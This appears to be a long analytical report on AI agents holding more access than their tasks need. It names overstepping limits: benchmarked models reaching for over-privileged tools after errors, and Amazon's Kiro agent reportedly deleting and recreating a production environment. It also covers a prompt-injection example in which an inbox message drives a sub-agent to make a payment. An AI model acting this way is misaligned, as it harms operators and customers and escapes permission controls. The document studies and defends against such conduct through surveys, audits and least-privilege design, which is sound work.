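*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in October 2026, including seven from the original test.

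| Model | Over-privileged, original test | Over-privileged, repeat | Used a powerful tool at any point, repeat | Completed the task, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
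| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% |

In the repeat, most models' rates stayed fairly close to the original, but Llama's fell by more than three quarters. Llama often responded to its first error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. Claude's rate was low, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

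In the repeat, models chose a powerful tool as their first step in only 0.2% to 12.9% of tasks. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 70.4% of tasks when the errors were present and in 8.1% after Parkinson and colleagues removed them. The original results for GPT-5.2 follow the same pattern. It chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

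These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal work, where ordinary tools don't all fail on the first call. But the test also leaves out many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Once an agent has tried every ordinary tool, using a powerful one no longer counts as over-privileged, even though a retry would have worked. Including those cases raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18.0% to 87.3%.

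This behaviour makes the logs less useful for finding excessive permissions. If an agent uses a database override once because the normal tool was down for a minute, a review that removes only unused permissions will keep the override. A reviewer can catch some of these cases by checking whether an ordinary tool had failed shortly before the agent used the permission.

### An access review that found no abuse

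In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a harder case from a system they deployed. Its agents checked the identity of people applying for a consumer-credit product in the United States. The agents retrieved credit-bureau data, verified documents, looked up policies and checked bank transfers.

The identity system could not limit a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received production service accounts with far more access than any single case required. Access reviews, which check for a job-related reason behind each grant, then found none for these accounts, although nobody had abused a tool.

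Excessive access can be a problem even if the agent never exceeds its task. Guda and colleagues point out that an auditor in a regulated business wants evidence that the agent *could not* have exceeded its task, but a log can only show that it did not. They say that excessive access led to adverse audit findings without any attack. The missing justification is also a practical problem, because a company can't calculate an agent's excess permissions until someone has written down what the agent needs.

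Their argument about European law is weaker. They write that an agent with access to tools beyond its instructions for use already breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Article 26(1) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to take measures to ensure they use it "in accordance with the instructions for use".

This duty covers only high-risk systems. The relevant entry in the Act, point 5(b) of Annex III, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Checking an applicant's identity is a different task, though a regulator might treat it as part of a larger credit system. The product was also for the American market, and the Act generally covers companies outside the EU only if they supply a system in the EU or people there use its output.

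A simpler objection is that a deployer could not have breached these duties in 2026. The EU has postponed them for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Guda and colleagues note. After that date, much will depend on the provider's instructions. Article 26(1) is about how an organisation uses a system, and holding an unused permission doesn't clearly violate instructions that never mention access. The argument would be much stronger if the instructions limited the agent to four named tools.

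### The AWS outage involving Kiro

Excess access may have contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

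The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Employees described another outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

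The two accounts agree more about permissions than about blame. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. If Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported, it had the same excessive permissions.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions did make that possible, since a role that allows deletion allows it for everyone who uses the role. However, an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the public accounts include no figures for comparison.

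Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A reviewer might well stop a deletion like the one the Financial Times described. But review alone doesn't reduce the permissions attached to an engineer's role, so someone at AWS still has to compare what each role allows with what its users are supposed to do.

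## What surveys say about agents with too much access

Survey researchers ask IT and security staff what they believe, what their company does or what has gone wrong. They do not compare an agent's permissions with what its job requires. Between a quarter and three quarters of respondents report a problem, depending on the question.

### Seven surveys and their questions

Aembit and Zenity each paid the Cloud Security Alliance to run an online survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives the dates and sample of the Zenity survey. For *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), Teleport, which sells identity controls for servers and databases, hired a market research firm to interview people by telephone.

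1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed staff at American companies. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports the results, and Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* (2026) adds the dates. The research firm EMA carried out another survey for Cequence. SecureWorld gives the most percentages from it, and TechInformed words the findings most carefully.

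| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Do agents often receive more access than necessary for their tasks? | 74% agreed |
| Teleport | December 2025 | 205 infrastructure security leaders | Do AI systems have more access than a person doing the same job would get? | 70% said yes |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | How often do agents exceed their intended permissions? | 53% occasionally or sometimes, 8% never |
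| 1Password | 26 May to 3 June 2026 | 1,000 IT, security and engineering staff | Do agents reach data outside their approval? | Yes at 41% of organisations |
| Cequence | Not stated, published in August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | What access do new agents receive? | 32.7% only what the task requires |
| Delinea | Not stated, published in 2026 | IT and security leaders, number not stated | Did an AI tool or agent access sensitive data beyond its task in the past year? | "Reported or suspected", without a separate percentage |
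| Illumio | Not stated | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Which problems with AI occurred in the past year? | About a quarter said an agent got into data it should not have seen |

Help Net Security quotes an Illumio executive on the last survey but does not state who paid for it, so Illumio's sponsorship is an inference. Teleport and Zenity published their results in 2026, but their respondents described conditions in late 2025, when many companies had fewer agents.

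### What 74% of respondents agreed with

The 74% in the Aembit result is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not the share of agents with too much access. Nobody examined any agents or permissions. Baron counted each respondent equally, whether their company ran two agents or a thousand.

53% of respondents somewhat agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 21% strongly agreed. Someone who had seen a few cases of access being granted carelessly could reasonably choose "somewhat agree".

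It is also unclear whose agents the respondents had in mind. The statement, as Baron reports it, is about AI agents in general, and 18% of respondents worked at organisations that used none. If those people answered, they were giving their view of other companies. In the same survey, 57% were moderately or very confident that agents had clearly defined identities and appropriately scoped access. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% of respondents (74 + 57 − 100) were confident of this and also agreed that agents often get too much access. Some of them may have thought their own company was an exception.

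People answering surveys also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Most of Aembit's respondents agreed with the worrying statements, for example that agents create access pathways that are difficult to monitor (79%) and that someone could manipulate an agent's prompt to obtain credentials (81%). Most also agreed with a reassuring one, that their policies explicitly differentiate between agents and human users (64%). These answers may all be sincere, but a researcher could check by showing half of the sample the opposite statement, that agents usually receive only the access they need, and seeing whether most people agree with that too.

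The answers to Baron's more practical questions were less dramatic. 19% of respondents said agents "often" inherit access that the company intended for a person or another system, 33% said "sometimes", 29% said "rarely or never", and 19% were unsure. When asked how the company typically determines an agent's access, 23% named the permissions of the person making the request, 18% named the agent's own permissions, and 4% said nobody explicitly limits it.

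A third of respondents did not know how often their company changes its agents' credentials. That is much easier to look up than whether an agent has more access than it needs, so some of the 74% probably answered from a general impression.

### Sampling error, and who chooses to answer

If the 228 respondents were a random sample, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 228) = 0.057), so the share among all such professionals would probably lie between 68% and 80%.

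Nothing in Baron's description of the method suggests a random sample. The Alliance ran the survey online and received 228 responses, but the report gives no response rate. People who worry about agents' access may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

Suppose 7,000 professionals see the invitation and 60% of them would agree with the statement. If 4% of those people respond but only 2% of the others do, 168 responses agree and 56 don't, so the survey shows 75% agreement instead of the true 60%. Sending out ten times as many invitations would shrink the margin of error but not the 15-point bias. The survey could also underestimate agreement, for instance if the companies with the worst problems prefer not to talk about them.

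The larger surveys have the same weakness. A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 3 points, but 1Password's respondents also chose to take part. Okta, which sells identity management, surveyed 306 security executives in six countries for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). A third were in the UK and 14% in the United States, so the "global" averages depend heavily on British answers, and the American figures come from only about 43 people.

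### Teleport's "4.5x"

In Teleport's survey, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access its task required. The incident rate was about 4.5 times as high in the over-privileged group.

Teleport's press release (2026) describes this as "4.5x more security incidents", and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) also reports 4.5 times as many incidents. But Teleport's percentages count organisations with at least one incident, not the incidents themselves. Suppose each group had 100 organisations. If the 76 affected organisations in the first group had one incident each and the 17 in the second had six each, the careful group would have had more incidents, 102 against 76. Nobody has published the incident counts, so the real ratio could also be well above 4.5.

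The incidents also include suspected ones. Across the whole sample, 35% of organisations had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one but couldn't prove it, for a total of 59%. Teleport does not state next to the 76% and 17% whether they include suspected incidents, but readers can check this because the report splits the sample in three ways, and the rates in each split should average out to the overall incident rate.

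| Higher group | Its share of the sample | Incident rate in the higher group | Incident rate in the rest | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more access than a person would get | 70% | 76% | 17% | 58% |
| Confident in its use of AI | 67% | 72% | 33% | 59% |
| Relies heavily on static credentials | 67% | 67% | 47% | 60% |

All three averages are close to 59% and far from 35%, so Teleport almost certainly included suspected incidents. An organisation that knows its AI has broad access may be quicker to suspect the AI when something breaks.

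Leaving out the suspected incidents would change the ratio. The lower group contains roughly 62 of the 205 organisations, so the 17% represents only about ten. If all ten had confirmed incidents, about 43% of the higher group would have had one, and the ratio would fall to 2.5. If some of the ten had only suspected incidents, the ratio would be higher than 2.5. The groups are also small enough for chance to affect the published ratio, which has a 95% range of about 2.5 to 8. The difference between the groups is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

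The first row of the table also suggests that Teleport's "over-privileged" group consists of the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person in the same role, because the average fits only with that definition. That is different from having more access than the task requires. An agent that checks every server's settings each night needs more access than a technician who looks after ten servers. Conversely, an agent with the same permissions as an employee who barely uses them would fall into the "least privilege" group.

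Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes chat interfaces, compliance automation and machine-to-machine communication, so the result covers more than agents.

### Why over-privilege and incidents might go together

More access lets an AI system do more damage, so some of the association is probably causal. But several other factors could produce the same pattern.

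The number of AI systems a company uses could by itself account for Teleport's ratio of 4.5. Suppose every system has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. A company with 9 systems then has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 71 has a 76% chance, about 4.5 times as high. The company with 71 systems is also more likely to have at least one with broad access.

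Incident rates in Teleport's report were highest in financial services (84%) and software (79%), compared with 40% in retail. Teleport says banks probably have a higher rate because they are further along in adopting AI, not because they are less secure.

Another possible explanation is that companies differ in how well they detect problems. A company with good logs and regular access reviews finds both its incidents and its agents' excessive access, while one that never checks may report appropriate access and no incidents.

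Hindsight could have the same effect, because Teleport asked about access and incidents in the same interview. A respondent who has dealt with an agent incident has learned which permissions the agent should not have had, while one whose company had no incident has had less reason to check. But incidents can also weaken the association, because a company that narrows its agents' access after an incident may then be counted in the "least privilege" group, even though the incident happened under broader access.

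*2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), an article on Teleport's website, presents the association between access and incident rates as causal under the heading "Applying least-privileged access to AI decreases incident rates by 4.5x". Pitts is more careful about the finding that organisations confident in their use of AI had more than twice the incident rate of the others. He suggests that the confident organisations had probably deployed more complex systems. The result on access should be treated with the same caution.

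Teleport could separate these explanations by comparing companies with similar numbers of AI systems and similar monitoring, and counting only incidents that happened after it recorded the systems' access. A sample with about ten affected organisations in one group is too small for this comparison.

### Confidence and practice in the Cequence survey

In Cequence's survey, 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% provisioned agents with least privilege.

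The 94% combines the 48.5% who were very confident with the 45.5% who were somewhat confident. IT Brew compares only the 48.5% with the 32.7% who use least privilege, so the gap is about 16 points instead of 61. IT Brew's comparison seems fairer, because a security chief who is "somewhat" confident has admitted some doubt.

The question about practice had several possible answers.

| How new agents get their access | Share |
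|---|---|
| They receive only the access their task requires | 32.7% |
| They receive broad standing access that someone reviews periodically | 38.1% |
| They receive broad standing access that someone reviews rarely or never | 7.9% |
| They receive all the permissions of whoever deployed them | Nearly 11% |
| There is no consistent process | Almost 9% |

TechInformed points out that this question was about new agents, whereas the confidence question covered the agents a company already had. A company in the second row might give new agents broad access and remove unused permissions at the first review, so its older agents could have only the access they need. An agent with all of its creator's permissions may also have no more than it needs, for example if the creator is a clerk who can only look up suppliers.

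A company without a least-privilege process may still give its agents only the access they need, but it has less reason to be confident of this. Companies that report having such a process may also have over-privileged agents, because the 32.7% figure is self-reported and nobody checked whether those agents' permissions matched their tasks.

That confidence is harder to defend because 47% of respondents in the same survey lacked an automated, central inventory of all their agents, according to TechInformed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 41% (94 + 47 − 100) were confident about their agents' access but lacked such an inventory.

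Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, told SecureWorld that such confidence is "usually measuring compliance, not cyber". In his experience, a company has a policy, people follow the process for creating an agent, and everyone assumes the result is secure. This explanation is plausible, though the survey had no question about why respondents were confident.

In surveys for other sponsors, leaders were also more confident than employees' answers justify. TechRadar's *'The risks of AI spread faster'* reports on a British survey for Dashlane, another password-manager company. In it, 92% of security executives said they knew about every AI agent in their organisation, while a quarter of employees admitted using tools their employer did not know about. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees used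 AI tools without approval. The executives and employees did not necessarily work for the same companies, and the unapproved tools may include chatbots that are not agents.

### How often agents go beyond their limits

Some sponsors asked about events instead of opinions. The Dashlane and Illumio questions concerned the past year.

| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | An agent got into data it should not have seen | About 25% |
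| Dashlane | An agent accessed data, systems or credentials without authorisation | About 33% |
| 1Password | Agents reach data outside their approval | 41% |
| Zenity | Agents exceed their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
| Cequence | An agent has acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |

The share tends to rise as the definition gets wider. Illumio's question covers only data, while Cequence's covers any action outside an agent's scope, and Cequence's published result has no time limit. The five figures are compatible because they measure different things.

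The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) explains the term "scope violation" as used in Zenity's survey. In one example, a procurement agent is meant to suggest suppliers but e-mails one to ask for a quote. The agent evidently had permission to send the e-mail, and may have needed it for other tasks. A scope violation can therefore occur without excess access, and extra permissions that an agent never uses cause no violation.

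People have also drawn different conclusions from Zenity's results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) calls violations "routine rather than exceptional" because 53% of respondents said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", though "occasionally" doesn't usually mean "routine". Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, went further and said violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He apparently reached this figure by subtracting the 8% who answered "never" from 100%, which also counts the remaining 39%, whose answers could range from "rarely" to "often" or "unsure".

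IT Brew quotes the report on Cequence's survey as also making a causal claim, that the growing gap between the permissions an agent has and those it needs is "the direct mechanism" behind the 65%. To support this, EMA would at least have to show that out-of-scope actions were less common at companies with least privilege, but the published figures give only one rate for the whole sample.

In 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information, but many agents need it for their work. The accounts agent, for example, cannot draft a payment without a supplier's bank details. Help Net Security also reports that respondents' agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. This figure is hard to interpret because Help Net Security does not explain the unit, and few respondents could have measured the volume of data.

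The best survey evidence comes from questions about respondents' own behavior, because people know what they did and have little reason to exaggerate a bad habit. In 1Password's survey, 53% of technical employees said they give agents overly permissive access, and 40% said they give them persistent access to systems or credentials. In the Dashlane survey, 15% of workers had given an AI tool access that they later discovered it should not have had. Of those workers, 43% believed the access was still active.

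### Findings that recur and findings that conflict

Access that stays active after a task is one of the more consistent findings. The 40% of developers in 1Password's survey are one example. Help Net Security reports that 42% of the leaders in Delinea's survey had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. In Cequence's survey, 46% gave new agents broad standing access, with or without regular reviews. The questions differ, but each is about a specific practice, and the results are within six points of one another.

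Respondents also often mention pressure to move quickly. Among Illumio's respondents, 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 68% of security executives in the Dashlane survey felt caught between adopting AI faster and protecting their organisation. An earlier Delinea report found that 90% of organisations pressure security teams to loosen identity controls for AI, according to Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises*. This pressure would explain why people grant broad access even when they know they shouldn't.

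The surveys seem to conflict most clearly on confidence. In Okta's survey, 81% of security executives were concerned about excessive AI access that nobody properly reviews, and only 46% were confident that they could centrally control what agents access. These findings and Cequence's 94% can both be true, because Okta asked about a general concern and the ability to control agents, while Cequence asked respondents to judge the result. A person can worry about a risk, lack central control and still believe that the company's six agents are set up properly.

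The answer scales also affect the comparison. Baron's 57% excludes the 19% who were "slightly confident". Including them gives 76%, which is closer to Cequence's 94% for "very" and "somewhat" confident. The scales don't explain the whole difference, because 48.5% of Cequence's respondents chose "very confident", compared with 17% of Aembit's. Cequence surveyed decision-makers, including chief information officers, who may know less about individual permissions than the people who set them up, or may be less willing to admit a problem.

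Shared and borrowed credentials show how much a result can depend on the question.

| Sponsor | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence | Agents share or inherit credentials from people or service accounts | 3% |
| Aembit | A shared or generic account typically determines an agent's access | 11% |
| Okta | The organisation uses shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access | 21% |
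| Aembit | Agents typically act through a shared or generic service account | 43% |

The two Aembit figures come from the same respondents. The question behind the 43% allowed several answers, so that figure could include companies with one shared account among many dedicated ones. For the 11%, respondents seem to have chosen only their most typical arrangement. Cequence's 3% is low because respondents could instead say that they required unique identities but did not enforce this consistently. Another 32.2% chose that answer, and some of their agents presumably share credentials too. People can therefore cite these surveys to argue either that shared accounts are rare or that they are everywhere.

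### Who pays for the surveys

All the sponsors sell products that would reduce the problem they describe. SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026) covers the 28 July 2026 launch of software that gives agents access for one task at a time. 1Password published its survey results the same day in Atwell's post *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (2026). Teleport displays the 4.5x figure on its website next to its products.

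The survey sponsors agree that companies have a problem but recommend different solutions, each resembling the sponsor's own product. Teleport advises companies to replace static credentials, Zenity's chief executive says security has to be at runtime, and Okta describes identity infrastructure as "both the problem and the solution". None of the surveys tested a solution, so they provide little evidence for choosing between them.

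Survey answers can be accurate even when the sponsor has a commercial interest. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the Aembit data, and Baron also published results less useful for selling access controls, such as the 57% who were confident in how their agents' access was scoped. A sponsor has more influence over the questions and the headline result than over the answers. Selection may also matter, since a company whose survey found that agents were well scoped would have little reason to announce it.

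Agreement between the sponsors' surveys is also weaker support than it seems, because the surveys are not fully independent. The Cloud Security Alliance conducted the surveys for Aembit, Zenity and Token Security, and it describes another, with 285 responses, for the identity company Strata. All four sponsors paid for their surveys and helped write the questions. If the Alliance reached similar people each time, several results may reflect the same respondents, or at least the same kind of respondents.

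It is hard to confirm that independent research supports these figures on excess access. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% reported a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte does not mainly sell identity software, but it does sell advice on AI, and governance covers far more than permissions. Economist Enterprise studied 804 executives, but with support from Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes.

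Measurements give the reply better support. The academic study of GitHub workflows found excessive permissions in nearly all of them, although these were ordinary scripts, not AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes records from customers of Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding AI in companies. The median organisation with at least one agent had seven, and the agents in the whole data set were spread over 15 platforms. Agents often used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who created them. At 74% of organisations, at least one Anthropic application was connected to other company software.

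These records don't depend on respondents, who may not know the answer or may not want to give it. But they come from one vendor's customers, and they show which connections exist without showing which ones the agents need. They are stronger evidence for the common claim that agents inherit people's access than for the claim that a particular share of agents has too much access.

### A study that would measure excess directly

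A better study would sample agents instead of opinions. Researchers could draw companies at random from a business register, combine consent records, cloud configuration and other sources into a list of each company's agents, and choose some of them at random. For each agent, they would then follow these steps:

1. They export every permission the agent's credentials allow, including those in separate applications such as a database.
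2. The agent's owner describes its tasks without seeing that export, including tasks that occur only once a year.
3. Two reviewers independently decide which permissions the tasks require, and the researchers report how often the reviewers disagree.
4. The researchers compare the result with a year of logs and ask the owner about any permission that the agent used but apparently did not need.
5. In a test copy of the system, they remove the permissions that seem excessive and run the agent's tasks to see whether any fail.

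The study could then report the share of agents with at least one excessive permission and the share of all agent permissions that are excessive. It should also examine some employees' accounts in the same way. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether agents have more excessive access than employees or the company grants too much to everyone.

Examining a few agents at each of many companies would give a more precise estimate than examining many agents at a few companies. Agents from one company often resemble each other because the same team sets them up. If the correlation between agents at the same company were 0.2, which is moderate, a sample of 400 agents from 20 companies would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 400 agents from 100 companies.

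Testing Teleport's claim would take an experiment. Several companies could randomly choose which agents lose their excess permissions now and which lose them a year later, then monitor both groups the same way. If 10% of agents normally cause an incident in a year and narrowing their access halves that, the experiment would need about 430 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if agents at the same company tend to fail together. Companies would knowingly leave some excess permissions in place for a year, so the experiment should exclude the most dangerous ones and remove them immediately.

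## Giving agents only the access a task needs

A company can narrow an agent's access without removing a permission. The accounts agent needs its mailbox permission to read invoices, but the company can limit which messages it reads, how long it can read them, and how much of each supplier's record it receives.

### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege. The table applies each level to the accounts agent, and the last column shows what could still go wrong if the company stopped there.

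| Level | Limit for the accounts agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Read mail, look up a supplier, create a draft | The agent creates a draft when no invoice has arrived |
| Whether the current step needs the tool | A draft only after the agent has read an invoice | The draft pays the wrong account |
| Which arguments the call may contain | The supplier on the invoice and the bank account on file | The supplier lookup returns more than the draft needs |
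| Which data comes back | The supplier's name and number, without the tax number | A sub-agent receives all of the agent's access |
| What a sub-agent receives | One invoice to read, with no access to the mailbox or accounts | The sub-agent misreads the amount |

Hiding tools from the model is weak on its own, because each remaining tool can still do everything it could before and the credential keeps the same permissions. If the harness holds a token that permits sending mail, an attacker who takes over the harness can send mail even though the model never saw a tool for it. The company therefore also has to remove that permission from the token.

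It is easy to overlook which data an agent can read. The agent could draft payments without reading suppliers' bank details from the database if the accounting system filled in each account from the supplier's number. To check invoices, the agent could use a separate tool that compares the account on the invoice with the one on file and returns only "same" or "different".

Surapani and colleagues show why sub-agents need their own limit. In their example, a user gives an agent read-only authority to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent hands this request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. Some token designs prevent this by letting the main agent add restrictions to a copy of its token before passing it on, such as limiting it to one invoice and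 five minutes. This works only if the service that receives the token can interpret the restrictions.

### The overlap of three sets

When an agent acts for a person, neither the person's rights nor the agent's are a safe limit on their own. The person may ask for something that company policy forbids the agent to do, and the agent may have tools that this person is not allowed to use. The agent should therefore hold at most the overlap of three sets:

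*allowed* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is the set of permissions the user has, *A* is the set the company allows the agent to have, and *T* is the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in every set. Suppose Maria Lopez asks the accounts agent to draft a payment for one invoice.

| Permission | Maria (*U*) | Agent's limit (*A*) | Task (*T*) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
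| Look up the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read suppliers' tax numbers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a payment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read personnel files | Yes | No | No | No |

Maria has six permissions and the agent's limit contains four, but the agent receives only three. If her colleague Tom may read invoices and look up suppliers but not create drafts, the agent receives only those two permissions when he makes the same request. Without *U* in the formula, Tom could use the agent to create drafts, which he is not allowed to do himself. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends delegated tokens because they pass on a user's authority without exceeding it.

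Taking the overlap does little to limit access when all three sets are broad. Suppose Maria can look up suppliers at all twelve of the company's subsidiaries because nobody removed her access after an old project. If the agent's limit and the task both say only "look up suppliers", the agent can do so at all twelve. The rule prevents this only if one of the sets names the supplier or at least the subsidiary. An agent that signs in with Maria's account has no agent limit (*A*) or task limit (*T*), so it gets all of her access (*U*).

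Sometimes no user is involved. For example, an incoming invoice normally triggers the accounts agent. The agent's access is then *A* ∩ *T*, and the company has to set the agent's limit more carefully because no person's rights restrict it further.

The rule can also be too strict. Tom may not have the right to read the payment history but still want to know whether the company has paid an invoice. The company could give him a tool that returns only "paid" or "not paid", which is safer than letting the agent exceed his rights.

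The formula also checks each permission separately, so the three that remain in Maria's example together still let the agent read strangers' text, use private data and change something. Calculating an overlap for each agent also doesn't prevent two agents from combining their permissions, which Parisel's model searches for.

### Credentials that last for one task

A company can enforce the overlap by issuing new credentials for every task. For one invoice, this could work as follows:

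1. The invoice arrives, and the program that starts the agents opens a task with its own number.
2. The harness proves which program it is. This first identity gives no access to the mailbox, the database or the accounting system.
3. The credential issuer works out the overlap and issues tokens for reading this message, looking up this supplier and creating one draft. They expire after ten minutes.
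4. Each service checks the token's permitted action and resource before it does anything.
5. When the draft exists, the issuer revokes the tokens and the company shuts down this copy of the agent.

The second step solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, which is that an agent needs a credential to ask for a credential. If the first credential already opened the mailbox, the agent would have the standing access that the company wanted to avoid.

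A token that expires quickly can still give an agent more access than its task needs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares several kinds of token. One has a valid signature, a task and an expiry time but no limit on actions or resources, so anyone who obtains it can use all of its access until it expires. A second kind also specifies the permitted actions and resources. A third adds a requirement to prove possession of a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The third kind passed all eight of the researchers' checks, which included stolen tokens and replayed proofs. The researchers wrote the permissions for each task themselves, so the checks do not show that software can work them out.

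If the accounts agent handles 40 invoices a day, one at a time, and each takes three minutes, its permission to create drafts is active for two hours a day instead of 24, which cuts the time in which someone could misuse it by about 92%. Creating a wrong draft takes only a second, so the harm possible within those two hours depends on the other limits.

A token's time limit can also be too long, so that the token still works after the task is finished, or too short, so that it expires partway through and the agent has to apply again. Revoking the token when the task ends, even if time remains, avoids the first problem, but the issuer then needs a reliable way to detect when that happens. Services that cache a token's status may also accept it for a while after the issuer has revoked it.

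### Proposing smaller permissions from past logs

Companies with hundreds of agents can't write every limit from scratch, so many start from the logs. Software lists the permissions that each agent holds and proposes deleting those that don't appear in the logs, and the agent's owner decides whether to delete them.

The main risk is that the software will propose deleting a permission the agent needs only for a rare task. Suppose the accounts agent needs a permission twice a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a log covering *t* years contains no use of it is *e*^(−2*t*). This is about 61% for a 90-day log, so the software would propose deleting the permission more often than not. A full year of logs reduces the chance to about 14%.

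Past misuse is harder to spot because it looks like need. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues would also use logs to add permissions. If an agent had to request the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the software would propose making it permanent. If that share were half, and a fault made the accounts agent e-mail suppliers in 12 of its last 20 tasks, the software would propose permanent permission to send mail. Parkinson and colleagues accept that frequent use shows at most operational need, not that permanent access is safe. Each proposal would therefore start a review, and a separate policy could forbid permanent access to anything dangerous.

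Owners also have to look at proposals together, since twenty reasonable additions can produce an agent with far too much access.

A company can limit the harm from removing a permission that an agent later needs by moving unused permissions to a list the agent may request from, instead of deleting them. The January comparison of tax numbers would then begin with a request for an hour's access rather than fail.

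### Predicting permissions from the task description

A person or a program has to determine *T* for each task. In the September 2026 evaluation, Noyan trained a small text classifier to do this, using 500 task descriptions labelled with the permissions each task needs. The classifier has 355 million parameters, so a company can run it on its own machines, and training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. For a new description, it estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. The system then grants each permission whose estimated probability is above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.

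Together, the classifier and the department's role limit reduced weighted access by the 84.4% mentioned earlier, but 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for enforcement should have a precision of at least 0.90 and leave fewer than 10% of tasks without all the permissions they needed, but no version met both conditions.

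At one common setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, granted too little access in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier. But it granted unnecessary access in 42% of tasks, compared with the classifier's 23%. A company would therefore prefer Haiku only if it worried more about interruptions than about misuse.

Adding the role limit to the classifier removed further permissions in only two tasks, and both tasks needed those permissions. Granting only the permissions that appear in every set therefore works only if each set is correct, because one outdated list can block a task that the other sets would allow.

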